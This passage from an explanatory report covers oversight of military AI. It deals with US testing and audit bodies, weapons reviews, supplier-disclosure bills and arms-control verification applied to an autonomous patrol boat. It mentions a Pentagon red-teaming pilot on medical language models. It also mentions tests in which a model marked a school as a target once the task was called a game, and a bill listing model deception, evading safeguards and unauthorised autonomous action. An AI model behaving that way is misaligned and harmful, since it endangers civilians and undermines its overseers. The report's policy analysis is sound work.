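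Congress asked DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 funding act on how the cuts had affected its testing, but the office had still not sent the report in May. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed to cut the office's funds by two-thirds. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would give the office new duties to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. In December, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contained a section on the office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports".

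### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO works for Congress and has a general right to see agencies' records. When an audit involves secrets, GAO usually writes a restricted report for legislators and a shorter one for the public. The audited department decides which facts need restricting, so it can influence what the public reads about it. In July 2026 the Department of Defense blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35, saying it contained controlled unclassified information, according to Responsible Statecraft. GAO can recommend fixes and check later whether the department has made them, but it can't compel the department to act.

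The department's inspector general reports to both the secretary and Congress. The secretary can stop an audit that needs information on sensitive matters, such as operational plans or intelligence, if stopping it is necessary for national security. Congress must be told within 30 days. A secretary who wanted to suppress the glare report could therefore block an audit, but could not easily hide having done so.

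This protection depends on an inspector who is willing to complain. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors. In September 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked defence officials to investigate whether the rush to adopt AI had led to faulty operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

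### Secret programmes in Congress

Congress handles most secret military spending through classified annexes to its defence bills and reports. Members can read these in secure rooms but cannot discuss them in public. The most sensitive weapons are in special access programmes. A separate law requires the defence secretary to report on these programmes to the defence committees every year and normally to notify the committees 30 days before starting a new one.

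The secretary may also waive the normal report if including the information would harm national security. Only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee then receive the information, at most a dozen legislators in all. They may have no engineer with a security clearance to help them ask which conditions an average error rate covers.

Legislators who discover a serious flaw can refuse to pay for the weapon, but usually can't tell voters why. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Few have followed him, since a member who reveals secrets can still lose access to classified information or be disciplined by colleagues.

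### Weapons reviews

Article 36 requires weapons reviews, which give military lawyers a chance to stop a weapon before it reaches the troops. The lawyers must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish the findings, or even tell other states that it carried out a review. Only a minority of the treaty's 174 parties are known to have a regular review procedure.

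The United States has not joined the treaty but requires similar reviews under its own policy. It has published a few of them. In the 1990s the journal *The Army Lawyer* printed US Army lawyer W. Hays Parks's review of a combat shotgun. Britain has a team of military lawyers to review weapons, and the Netherlands has an advisory committee of defence and foreign ministry officials, but neither country routinely publishes its conclusions. Outsiders therefore cannot find out how often lawyers reject a weapon, or whether they have ever rejected an autonomous one.

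Governments have a reason not to publish full legal reviews of weapons. A full review would reveal what the weapon does and how accurately, and lawyers might write less frankly if they expected rivals to quote them. But a state could publish how many reviews it held and how many weapons it restricted or rejected without describing any weapon. These figures would at least show that reviews take place and sometimes lead to restrictions or rejections.

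The review also depends on what the testers tell the lawyers. A lawyer who sees the patrol boat's results in low sun, not just its average results, can approve the boat on condition that an operator takes over at dawn. Each time the engineers retrain the recogniser, somebody has to decide whether the boat has changed enough to need a new review, so monthly updates would add a lot to the legal office's work.

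### Public lists that leave out the military

American civilian agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700, from sorting mail to reading medical scans. The rules exempt the Department of Defense from listing its individual uses and exempt the intelligence agencies entirely. The public learned that the department had 378 uses only because the Government Accountability Office asked while auditing the department's Responsible AI policy.

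The exemption covers much more than weapons. The navy understandably doesn't want to list an AI that finds submarines, but the department can also omit software that schedules dental appointments. A list of only the harmless uses might still help an enemy a little, who could estimate the rest from what was missing. That risk seems small compared with the benefit of knowing which decisions about soldiers and their families involve AI.

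The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. The preamble justifies this exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that the international law of war is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for. If a port authority used the patrol boat's recogniser to manage civilian traffic, the act would apply to the port's version, and the authority might have to document errors that the navy could keep secret in the same model.

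### Ways to report a flaw

Anybody may find a flaw, not only the overseers who review programmes one at a time. In 2016 the Pentagon ran a bug bounty called "Hack the Pentagon", which offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws in some of its public websites. About 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws. Later that year the department opened a permanent vulnerability disclosure programme, under which it pays nothing but promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. By March 2024 it had received 50,000 reports through the programme.

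The permanent programme covers systems that the public can reach over the internet, so a researcher couldn't use it to test a warship. The military has occasionally let selected outsiders attack weapons equipment. In 2019 a team of seven vetted hackers in Las Vegas found serious weaknesses in a device that collects data from the F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors in flight. Vetting reduces the chance of a leak, but it also means fewer people can look for weaknesses.

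The department has tried something similar with AI. In January 2025 its chief digital and AI office announced the results of a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot, in which many people try to make a model fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three commercial language models on summarising medical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. They recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Some of these may be duplicates or matters of taste, so the number of actual flaws may be lower. Still, doctors could recognise a dangerous answer about a drug that an engineer would miss. Trawler skippers might likewise spot the patrol boat's mistakes, but the navy could hardly invite a crowd of them to look for weaknesses it wanted to keep secret.

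When the US government finds a flaw in a product that others also use, it has to choose between reporting the flaw so it can be fixed and keeping it secret for spying. Officials from defence, intelligence, commerce and other departments decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. It does not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot work out what share it discloses.

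The charter dates from before the spread of large AI models, and its definition of a vulnerability fits a software flaw better than an error that a model has learned. If intelligence officers discovered that a commercial recogniser used in both the patrol boat and an enemy's drones failed in low sun, it is unclear whether they would have to submit the failure to the process. They would have a strong motive to stay silent, which would leave their own boat's crew at risk.

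### Candid testimony after an accident

After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually holds two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses and the manufacturers' engineers that nobody will use their statements to punish them or as evidence in a lawsuit. A separate accident board collects evidence for legal purposes and normally publishes its report. The safety board gives the accident board the factual material, such as flight data, but withholds the protected statements and its own deliberations.

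The US Supreme Court backed this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), holding unanimously that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from a safety investigation into an accident in which a pilot was badly hurt after ejecting. The reasoning was that pilots and engineers would say less if their words could end up in court. The size of this effect is hard to measure, but a mechanic who forgot to fit a bolt has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

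Although the privilege restricts information, it may help the force learn more about its own weaknesses. An autonomous boat that rammed a trawler would have no crew to question, so investigators would depend on the logs and on the people who built, tested and deployed it. Under the privilege, a test engineer might admit that she had seen the glare problem a year earlier and that her manager had removed it from a report. But the fishermen's families would not read her statement, and would learn only what the public inquiry could establish without it.

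The privilege covers only mishaps. The military generally examines a suspected unlawful strike, such as the one in Minab, through an investigation that can lead to punishment, so witnesses have more reason to be careful about what they say.

The American arrangements in force compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | What the public does not see | What happens after a bad finding |
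|---|---|---|---|
| Testing office | Director to the secretary and Congress | Classified results | Office recommends repairs; the department may field the weapon anyway |
| GAO audit | Auditors to Congress | Facts the department restricts | Recommendations and later checks |
| Inspector general | Inspector to the secretary and Congress | Restricted reports | Recommendations; Congress hears if the secretary blocks an audit |
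| Special access programme | Secretary to the defence committees, or only their leaders | Almost everything | Congress can withhold money |
| Weapons review | Lawyers to officials in the department | Nearly always the whole review | Lawyers can object, but outsiders cannot check the result |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Outsiders to the department | Most reported flaws | Department repairs the flaw |
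| Safety investigation | Investigators to commanders | Protected testimony and analysis | Changes to training or equipment; a second inquiry usually publishes |

### What suppliers would have to report

These arrangements mostly assume that the department knows how its weapons work. With commercial AI models, the supplier may know about a flaw when the department does not. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require companies that provide the most advanced models to report within 72 hours any theft of a model, foreign attempt to access it, compromise of its supply chain or tampering with its training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior".

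The bill's definition of such behaviour includes deception, evading safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and a marked increase in hacking ability. It also covers other behaviour that poses a significant risk to the department's operations or people, provided the company has not already disclosed it. If a company discovered that its model would mark a school as a target once someone called the task a game, as happened in Vals AI's tests, it would probably have to report this within a week. The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. The public would not be told directly, because the bill requires the department to protect information about vulnerabilities.

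The reporting section sets no special penalty for a company that fails to report. The duty would be a clause in the company's contract, so the department would have to use the ordinary remedies for breach, which it may hesitate to use against a supplier it depends on. The section would also not cover the patrol boat, because the boat's recogniser is a small specialised model and the bill is aimed at large ones.

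Other parts of the bill would cover the boat. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, the department would have to document the weapon's known limitations and failure modes and get a senior official's written approval. Congress would normally get a summary of the tests and limitations 15 days in advance. The person accountable for the weapon would need training in how it fails. That requirement addresses the planning officer's problem more directly than any rule now in force, because the navy could not meet it while hiding the glare report from the person in charge of the dawn patrol.

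The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee on 2 June 2026, the day Gillibrand introduced it. The committee's draft defence bill, finished eight days later, largely follows a different proposal. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require weapons to keep records of how they select targets and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a repository could, at least among the American services, solve the problem of the ten navies that each see a fault too rarely to recognise it.

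Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill in the autumn. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. The bill sets similar deadlines of 72 hours and seven days, and companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that their disclosures to the department were still accurate and complete. Banks presents it mainly as a defence against spies and insiders, which may win votes that a bill about model behaviour would not.

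*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Vincent lists four of them, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, among the companies that agreed in May to put their technology on the department's classified networks.

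Nothing published so far extends these audits to classified uses. The commitments concern the companies' internal controls, so an auditor might examine how OpenAI tests a model before delivering it. The auditor would need clearances and the department's permission to see what the model then does in a targeting cell, and even the company may not see that. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could settle whether the audits cover classified uses.

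### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E, which has its own statute and publishes an annual report on weapons. Parliament relies on the National Audit Office, which has a legal right to the ministry's documents, and on the Commons Defence Committee, which questions ministers and officials. British law gives citizens one advantage over Americans. A US agency can withhold a record simply because officials have properly classified it. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, a ministry that relies on the defence exemption must show that disclosure would be likely to cause harm and that the harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A fishing crew could argue that the public interest in its safety outweighs the harm, and appeal to an independent commissioner. It might well lose, because the act also has exemptions for national security and for the intelligence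 services.

Britain has been relatively open about accidents. The Defence Safety Authority publishes the reports of many service inquiries with passages blacked out, including several on crashes of the Army's Watchkeeper drone. The inquiry into a crash in Wales in 2014 found that the drone's computer had wrongly registered a landing while the drone was still in the air. The crew had used an override that removed some of the drone's protections. Publishing this is close to publishing the glare report, since readers learn how an automated system failed and in what circumstances. The Ministry of Defence evidently decided that informing other crews and the public would not help an enemy much.

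The UK Ministry of Defence has been less good at passing bad news upwards. Noise and vibration from the Ajax armoured vehicle harmed soldiers during trials, and an official review by David King in 2021 found that the ministry had received warnings well before it acted on them. The ministry published the review, but this meant Parliament could read in detail how the warnings had failed to reach the people in charge only after soldiers had been hurt.

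Article 68 of the Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for, unless this would conflict with the interests of the state. The defence ministry also sends parliament letters at set stages of large purchases, and can put sensitive details in a confidential annex. These rules give Dutch legislators a stronger formal position than British legislators have.

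In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives there blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry soon had indications of civilian deaths, but the minister told parliament that no Dutch strikes were known to have killed civilians. The public learned of the Dutch role in October 2019 from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. Ank Bijleveld, who was defence minister by then, narrowly survived a vote of no confidence. In January 2025 a commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the Dutch had relied too heavily on their allies' intelligence about the site and that parliament had received wrong information. The ministry had told the commission that a video of the damage no longer existed, but it found the video weeks after the commission reported.

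## What do states disclose to one another about their weapons?

Governments that tell their own parliaments so little still send regular reports about their weapons to foreign states, including hostile ones. The simplest report is a form that an official fills in once a year. At the other extreme, Russian inspectors have counted the warheads on American nuclear missiles. These arrangements show how much rivals will reveal to each other and when they stop sharing, although none was designed for software.

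### Forms and notices

The UN Register of Conventional Arms dates from 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had drawn attention to how many weapons other countries had sold Iraq. Each year governments may report how many tanks, armoured vehicles, large guns, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles they bought or sold abroad. They need not say how well the weapons work. About 120 states a year took part around 2000, and far fewer do now. China did not take part for about a decade because the United States had listed American arms sales to Taiwan. Armed drones now count as combat aircraft, but a ship under 500 tonnes counts only if it carries missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres, so a small patrol boat armed only with a gun would not appear, whatever its software could do.

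Under the Hague Code of Conduct (2002), more than 140 states have promised to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. A notice gives the general class of missile, the launch area, the planned time and the direction of flight, but not the missile's accuracy or payload. The code is voluntary, and Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining that others, including the United States, were not sending any. China has never joined, but it warned the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

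Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly returns on their high-security laboratories, and later extended the returns to cover defence research, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Only about half of the parties now send returns, and nobody checks them. The Soviet Union sent returns from 1987 while it was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 journalists revealed that the United States had left some biodefence projects out of its returns. Returns can reassure neighbours about an honest state, but neighbours cannot tell from the returns alone whether a state is honest.

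### Visits and flights

Under the Vienna Document, the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe tell each other every year where their military units are and what major equipment they hold. They give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more and invite observers to those with 13,000 or more. Each must accept up to three inspections a year, though it may keep inspectors out of sensitive places.

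Russia found ways to comply with the Vienna Document without revealing much. It called exercises at short notice, which the rules exempt from advance notification. In 2017 it announced 12,700 troops for a joint exercise with Belarus, but several NATO governments thought the exercise was far larger. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's emergency procedure to ask why Russian troops were massing on its border. Russia did not answer, which was itself a warning, and invaded within two weeks. It has since stopped exchanging data.

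The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly over each other's territory and photograph anything below. Its rules protected secrets by limiting the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to see how the tank's gun sight worked. Other members examined the aircraft and its sensors beforehand, officers from the observed country joined the flight, and any member could get copies of the pictures.

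Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights between 2002 and 2020. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and the United States responded with limits of its own. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Both could still use their satellites, so members without satellites lost the most.

### Managed access to a chemical plant

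The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by letting inspectors inside buildings. They routinely visit sites that states have declared. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another country that it suspects. To stop this from becoming a licence to spy, the treaty sets out a procedure called managed access:

1. The accusing state names the site and its suspicion. The treaty's executive council has 12 hours to block the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
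2. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country. It must let the team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of landing, and in the meantime the inspectors can watch the exits.
3. The host prepares the site. Its staff may lock away papers, log off computers and put covers over secret equipment.
4. The host can limit the chemical analysis. Instead of a full list of what a sample contains, the inspectors learn only whether it contains substances that the treaty covers or their breakdown products.
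5. If the host does not want to open every room, it can let the inspectors choose a certain number at random.
6. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

Choosing buildings at random limits what inspectors see, but a state that cheats still risks being caught. If a site has 20 buildings and one contains a weapons laboratory, a team that inspects five has a 25% chance of finding it. If two buildings contain evidence, the chance of finding any is about 45%. In trial inspections before the treaty, Britain used methods like this at some of its own secret military sites and concluded that it could satisfy inspectors and still protect its important secrets.

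No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has never been tested in a real accusation. The routine system has a strong record with declared weapons. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The system has done much worse with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Perkovich notes in *No Losers*, a paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that Russia used them to assassinate people.

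### Counting warheads

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was even more intrusive. From 2011 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each side inspect the other 18 times a year. Inspectors named the base they would visit only after they had arrived in the country, and the base then had to stop moving its missiles. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The crew took off its nose cone and covered each warhead out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors then counted the covered shapes. If the hosts said one of the shapes was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

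Inspectors learned nothing about the warhead's design, the missile's accuracy or its targets, but a side that cheated ran a serious risk of being caught. If one missile in five carried an extra warhead, and inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year, they would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one violation. The two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

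Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. When President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty in February 2023, he accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect such sites. Whatever his motives, he was describing the transparency–security trade-off. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer visit the bases to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

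### A box that answers yes or no

The covers that hid warheads during New START inspections worked because inspectors only had to count the warheads. A deeper treaty might limit warheads in storage or require states to dismantle them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead and not a dummy. They could do this by measuring the container's radiation, but the full spectrum would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

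An *information barrier* is a device that measures the secret and displays only a yes or a no. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. In their exercises Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear state. A typical inspection with such a device would go like this:

1. Both sides agree on a question, such as whether the container holds plutonium of the purity used in weapons.
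2. They design a simple device together and build several copies. It has a radiation detector, a small processor that compares the reading with the agreed limit, and a red and a green light.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes others away to pull apart, looking for hidden switches. The host checks that the chosen copy has no way to transmit or store the reading.
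4. They try the device on a known source to make sure that it works.
5. Host staff place the sealed container beside it. A green light means yes, and nobody sees the spectrum.
6. The host keeps the used device. The inspector may never open it, in case some trace of the reading remains.

The main difficulty is getting both sides to trust the same device. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass, and the host worries that it will reveal secret information.

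In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording secret information about its design. Suppose that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 650 to another. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 700 and 350 counts. A genuine warhead brings both totals to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design, while a dummy would produce uneven totals.

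The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors with numbers that would make a dummy warhead pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which on a reference warhead taken from a missile in service. A host who has loaded one set falsely has a 50% chance of being caught each time, and so a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten rounds. Researchers have tried the method on metal cubes, but no treaty has yet used it or any information barrier on warheads.

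### What has no counterpart in software

All these arrangements involve counting objects, watching them move or testing for a substance. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they all rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. The table applies each arrangement to the patrol boat, supposing it was large enough to be counted.

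| Arrangement | What the neighbour would learn | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| UN Register | How many such boats the navy bought abroad | Whether they can fire by themselves |
| Hague Code | When and where the navy will test a boat | How the test went |
| Biological returns | Which laboratories work on the boat | Whether the list is complete |
| Vienna Document | The boat's unit and home port | When the boat may fire |
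| Open Skies | That the boat is at its berth | Which software it runs |
| Managed access | That some rooms contain no banned part | How the permitted parts behave |
| New START | The exact number of boats, with serial numbers | The error rate in low sun |

An inspector can identify a warhead in one visit, but would need more than one to establish how often an autonomous boat misidentifies trawlers, because the error rate can vary with the weather. The delays that managed access allows would also matter more for the boat. A chemical plant cannot remove every trace of nerve agent in 108 hours, but a navy could easily replace the boat's software in that time.

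To limit what it discloses, the navy could use an information barrier. It would run the boat's recogniser inside a sealed device against a secret set of test images, and the neighbour would see only a green light if the recogniser misread fewer than one vessel in 500. However, if the boat failed a test in low sun, the neighbour would learn when to attack. This differs from a failed warhead inspection, where the host is at worst caught lying about what a container holds.

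An inspector who can choose the questions can locate a weakness even from single-word answers. Suppose he asks whether the boat passes with the sun above 45 degrees, then above 22, and so on, halving the range each time. He can find the angle at which it starts to fail, to within one degree, after seven questions, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the questions beforehand and allow no follow-ups. Repeating the test after each update would reveal more, because the neighbour would learn from a change from green to red that the latest version had broken something.

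Perkovich similarly argues that states cannot verifiably limit cyber weapons that attack command systems. At most, they can agree not to use them against certain targets, or agree to stop malicious code from spreading.

### What states have told the UN about military AI

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. The resolution, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked governments for their views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. In committee, 165 states had voted for the text and only Russia and North Korea against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

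The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains the states' replies. By the deadline, 31 states had answered, including China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Israel and Ukraine, but not the United States. In the report's summary, states describe what AI could do for them, from maintenance to identifying threats, and affirm that their own use complies with international law. They also worry about "black boxes", poor testing and excessive trust in machines. The summary gives no error rates or test results for any system and describes no failures.

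In its reply, Argentina asked for "verifiable safeguards" but also for no premature rules that would limit the development of legitimate defensive technology. Other states, which the summary does not name, warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" or said that "meaningful human control" was too vague a term. Several suggested that AI might help to monitor arms control agreements. The secretary-general urged regional organisations to develop transparency and confidence-building measures, and all states to set up a dedicated process.

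*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a road map from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests what such a process might produce. States would first agree on principles, then turn them into voluntary norms, perhaps with technical documents on assurance and protocols for testing. They would also agree on practical confidence-building measures. At home, each state would publish a strategy and say who is accountable. The United Nations noted in another report that more states are adopting national strategies on the subject. From a strategy, a neighbouring state can at least learn which office is responsible for the patrol boat and where to send a complaint.

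The great powers have become less willing to take part. In 2025 a follow-up resolution proposed little more than a three-day meeting. The United Nations recorded that the Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

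UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed proposals ranging from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting, but agreed on little except to continue discussions. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. In November, a UN committee adopted Russia's resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution does not cover military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

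China's position is less clear. It sent a reply in 2025, and it neither opposed that year's resolution nor abstained. The UN summary includes, without attribution, the view that states should not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI or let it become a tool of hegemony. China used very similar language in a 2021 position paper, but that paper is about intentions and contains no information about particular Chinese systems.

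The most specific promise between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them, but neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. A year later the United States and Russia voted against a UN resolution that called on nuclear-armed states to keep such decisions under human control.

Some diplomats hope that the Geneva talks will grow into a permanent forum to replace today's scattered initiatives. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from a Geneva security institute, describes that potential but identifies the great powers' reluctance as a likely obstacle. In such a forum, the neighbour could at least ask about the patrol boat, though nothing proposed so far would oblige the navy to answer.

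### What allies share

Allies exchange much more, but they also guard what they consider most valuable. Under NATO's security rules, the country that supplies a secret keeps control of it, and other members need its consent to pass it on. In 2022 the alliance set up a review board for data and AI, which began work on a certification standard for responsible use. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for an alliance-wide testing network. Neither the board nor the strategy requires members to share their own test results. NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025, so allied officers can now learn together how the same tool behaves, although an American company owns the software.

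In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States held a trial in Britain under their AUKUS partnership. They used jointly developed target-recognition models on each other's drones and retrained the models in flight. Partners who work this way learn the weak spots in each other's systems, even if no one writes them down.

The F-35 programme shows the limits of what allies disclose to one another. In 2009 the United States said it would not give the fighter's source code to any country buying the aircraft, though Britain had pressed hard for access. Instead it set up facilities in Florida where partners can help prepare the data files describing the radars and missiles the aircraft may encounter. The partners can thus adapt the fighter to the threats they face without seeing how its software works. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a NATO member, from the programme for buying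 a Russian air-defence system, which it feared would collect information about the fighter. A navy that told its allies about the glare would similarly have to consider which other countries had radars and technicians in those allies' harbours.

### What survives distrust

Perkovich recalls an old complaint that states can get arms control only when relations are good enough for them not to need it. New START and Open Skies seem to support this, but some exchanges have continued even when relations were bad. Every 1 January since 1992, India and Pakistan have given each other lists of nuclear facilities that they have promised not to attack. They did so in 2026, less than a year after four days of air and missile strikes on each other. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

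In both cases the sender benefits even if it assumes the worst about the other side. A state that announces a missile test protects itself from an enemy that might mistake the test for an attack, and one that lists a reactor hopes to keep it from being bombed. The exchanges cover the same narrow information every year, so nobody has to negotiate what to reveal when tensions are high. They don't involve foreign officers visiting bases, and they don't fix a balance of forces. Perkovich argues that when a treaty fixes such a balance and the balance then shifts, the side that loses from the shift has a reason to cheat or leave. In his account, Russia has tended to cheat and the United States to withdraw.

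The chemical weapons inspections also survive because staying outside the treaty is expensive. Parties may not sell certain industrial chemicals to countries that have not joined, so chemical companies benefit from their government's membership. Governments do not yet get any similar reward for reporting on their military AI.

These cases are few, and an exchange can last without being very useful. The Indian and Pakistani lists have probably lasted partly because they reveal so little, and neither side can check that the other's list is complete. New START gave each government far better evidence and lasted 15 years, nine of them with inspections. For the patrol boat, the kind of exchange likely to last would be a notice that crewless boats patrol the anchorage and never fire first. The navy would have reason to send it even to a government it expected to fight.

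## Can behaviour be checked without exposing weaknesses?

If a navy tells a neighbouring government that its patrol boat never fires first, that government has only the navy's word for it. States often accept such promises without checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, observe that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any compliance measures. But an army knows which bullets it has issued, whereas a navy can break its promise about the boat by accident. The neighbouring government would therefore want evidence even if it trusted the navy's intentions.

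### Watching what the boat does

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It requires ships to avoid collisions and stay out of each other's formations, and it forbids simulated attacks and shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. The navies also consult regularly. Officers on both sides can see and film a dangerous manoeuvre, so neither navy has to show the other how its ships work.

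In a CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model, mainly for the air and the sea. States would tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas and might set up a hotline for incidents. A neighbour can see whether the patrol boat cuts across a trawler's bow without seeing its code. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old European rules for warships and privateers that spent long periods out of contact with their governments.

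The proposed "shoot-second" rule is the same as the patrol boat's. If every boat followed it, none would deliberately start a fight, but the rule gives less protection against mistakes. Suppose each boat mistakes a harmless flash for gunfire in one encounter in 10,000. When two boats meet, the chance that one of them makes this mistake is about one in 5,000. That boat would fire, and the other, now really under fire, might shoot back. With 20 such meetings a day, boats could exchange fire about every 250 days, even though both navies had programmed them to shoot second. The agreement would need a further rule, for example that after a single apparent shot a boat must withdraw and call its operator unless something has hit it.

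Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous vessels with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. A captain who saw the mark would know nobody was aboard to hail. But a navy could easily mark a vessel falsely, and an accurate mark could reveal a weakness. If the patrol boat showed a blue light whenever its operator had control, the light would come on at the same sun angle every morning, and the neighbour would soon guess that the system worked poorly at that angle.

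The navy could promise to keep the boat out of the fishing ground. This kind of promise is easier to check and reveals nothing about the software, because anyone with a radar can see where the boat is. It is politically difficult, though, because the areas where a clash is most likely are often those that both states claim, and a government may fear that keeping its boats out will weaken its claim.

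A broad rule of conduct can even protect a weakness without naming it. The 1972 ban on shining lights at a ship's bridge was meant to protect officers' eyes. A new agreement could extend it to cameras, which would forbid the neighbour to dazzle the patrol boat in peacetime but would not prevent glare from the sun. The navy could propose this without hinting at its glare problem, because the precedent is more than fifty years old.

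The main weakness of all these rules is that conduct in peacetime may not predict conduct in war. Suppose the neighbour watches 6,000 encounters and sees no unprovoked shot. By the 3/n rule, the boat fires without cause in fewer than one encounter in 2,000, but this estimate applies only to the kind of encounter the neighbour watched. Few of those would have included a flare or anything else resembling gunfire. The navy may also have separate wartime rules, which it can load in minutes and which the neighbour will not see in use before a war.

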